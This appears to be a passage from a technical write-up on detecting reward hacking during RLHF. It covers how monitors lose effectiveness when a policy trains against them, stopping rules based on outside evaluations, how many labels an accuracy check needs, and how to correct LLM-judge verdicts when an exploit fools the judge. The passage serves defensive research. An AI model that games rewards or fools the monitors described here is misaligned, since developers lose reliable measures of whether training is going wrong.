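An alarm that works may stop working if the policy is penalized for setting it off. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works once the policy trains against it. Adjusting the settings and restarting until the alarm stays quiet applies milder pressure but can have a similar effect, because it selects for runs that don't trigger the alarm, whether or not their reward models are accurate. At least one check should therefore play no part in training or in choosing between runs.

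### Stopping on outside evaluations

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose an alarm based on outside evaluations, such as scores on a held-out benchmark. It stops a run after the evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. They tested it only in a simulator of a shared computing platform, where 60% of the RLHF runs peaked and then declined, and the other 40% improved throughout.

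| Stopping rule | Share of declining runs stopped | Share of healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, halfway through the run | 100% | 64.5% |

A comparison based only on computing time would have favored the fixed rule, which saved the most time but stopped most of the healthy runs. More frequent evaluations increased the savings, from less than 1% of the planned computing time when evaluating after every 30% of a run to 10% at the default interval of 15% and 24% at an interval of 5%.

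The false-alarm rate is probably low because the simulated healthy runs keep improving to the end. Real runs often level off. If the true score is flat and the measurements vary only by chance, six evaluations contain two consecutive declines 52% of the time. The rule also can't give advance warning, because it triggers only after quality falls. A label-free estimate would be worth having if it gave that warning, or if good outside evaluations were too expensive to repeat.

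### How many labels a direct check needs

Fresh labels are cheaper than they may seem when the question is only whether accuracy has fallen a lot. Suppose accuracy was 75% at the start, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 65%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of labeled pairs needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.75 − 0.65)]²

= [(0.712 + 0.401) / 0.10]² ≈ 124,

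or 125 to be safe. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that leave 5% and 20% above them. The test is one-sided, meaning that it looks only for a fall. In practice, the developer collects labels for 125 random pairs from different prompts and raises the alarm if the reward model ranks 85 or fewer correctly.

This assumes that the 75% baseline is already known from many old labels. If the baseline also comes from a small sample, the check needs about 259 pairs at each of the two checkpoints. Smaller falls take many more pairs to detect, about 483 for a fall from 75% to 70% even when the baseline is known.

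Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. With a 5% chance at each of 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one is 64%. Lowering the chance to 0.25% per check keeps the total near 5%, but raises the number of labeled pairs needed to about 262 per check, or 5,240 for the run. Checking only when a label-free alarm fires could avoid most of that labeling, provided the alarm doesn't miss an exploit. A few checks at fixed times guard against such a miss.

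### Using the estimates to direct an audit

Label-free signals can also make each label more informative. The developer divides the new pairs into groups, using margins, unfamiliarity or visible features such as lists, and labels a random sample from each. The estimated accuracy is the sum, over all groups, of

(group's share of the new pairs) × (accuracy on its labeled pairs).

The signal doesn't have to be calibrated, because it is only used to sort the pairs into groups. In the example where half of the outputs use the trick, half of the pairs contain exactly one such output. Accuracy is 10% on those pairs and 75% on the rest. Splitting 100 labels evenly between the two groups estimates overall accuracy as precisely as labeling about 176 random pairs.

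Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this kind of audit on language models' answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, grouped by the confidence the models reported. With 200 labels, the estimate of one model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. The usual formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for a plain random sample. Giving every group the same number of labels produced an error of 4.6 points, worse than not grouping at all, because the model had reported similar confidence for most of its answers, so many labels went to tiny groups.

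Labeling only the pairs with small margins would miss exploits that win by large margins. Disagreement between reward models may also be a poor way to form the groups, because Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random.

Another way to stretch a few labels is to add many verdicts from a language model judge. Let s be the share of correctly ranked pairs on which the judge agrees with the reward model, f the share of misranked pairs on which it agrees, and q its overall rate of agreement. Then

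pair accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f).

If s is 90%, f is 30% and the judge agrees with the reward model on 69% of new pairs, accuracy is 0.39 / 0.60 = 65%. The correction uses the judge's error rates rather than the chance that an approved item is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that this chance changes with true accuracy, even if the judge is as reliable as before.

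An exploit that fools the judge changes the error rates. If f rises to 60% while accuracy is still 65%, the judge agrees on 79.5% of pairs, and the formula with the old value of f puts accuracy at 82.5%. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates again with new labels, and this can take more labels than measuring accuracy directly. With the original rates, it takes about 1.5 times as many for the same precision. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and found that only 6 of the 56 combinations could save any labels this way, and none could on a second benchmark, which used images. Most of the judges recognized correct answers well, but several also accepted many wrong ones.

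That calculation uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference uses them more efficiently, by starting from the judge's verdicts and correcting their average error:

estimated accuracy = judge's agreement rate on all new pairs + (reward model's accuracy on the labeled pairs − judge's agreement rate on the labeled pairs).

With the same judge and plenty of verdicts, 125 human labels give about as much information as 169 would alone. If the exploit then raises f to 60%, the estimate is still right on average, because the labeled pairs reveal the judge's new mistakes, but it becomes slightly less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. The estimate stays right on average only if the labeled pairs are a random sample from the current checkpoint.

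Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the accuracy and the judge's error rates together. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate and keep the estimate within it. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. When they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, roughly the same improvement as having 40% more labels. The improvement was largest when there were the fewest human labels.
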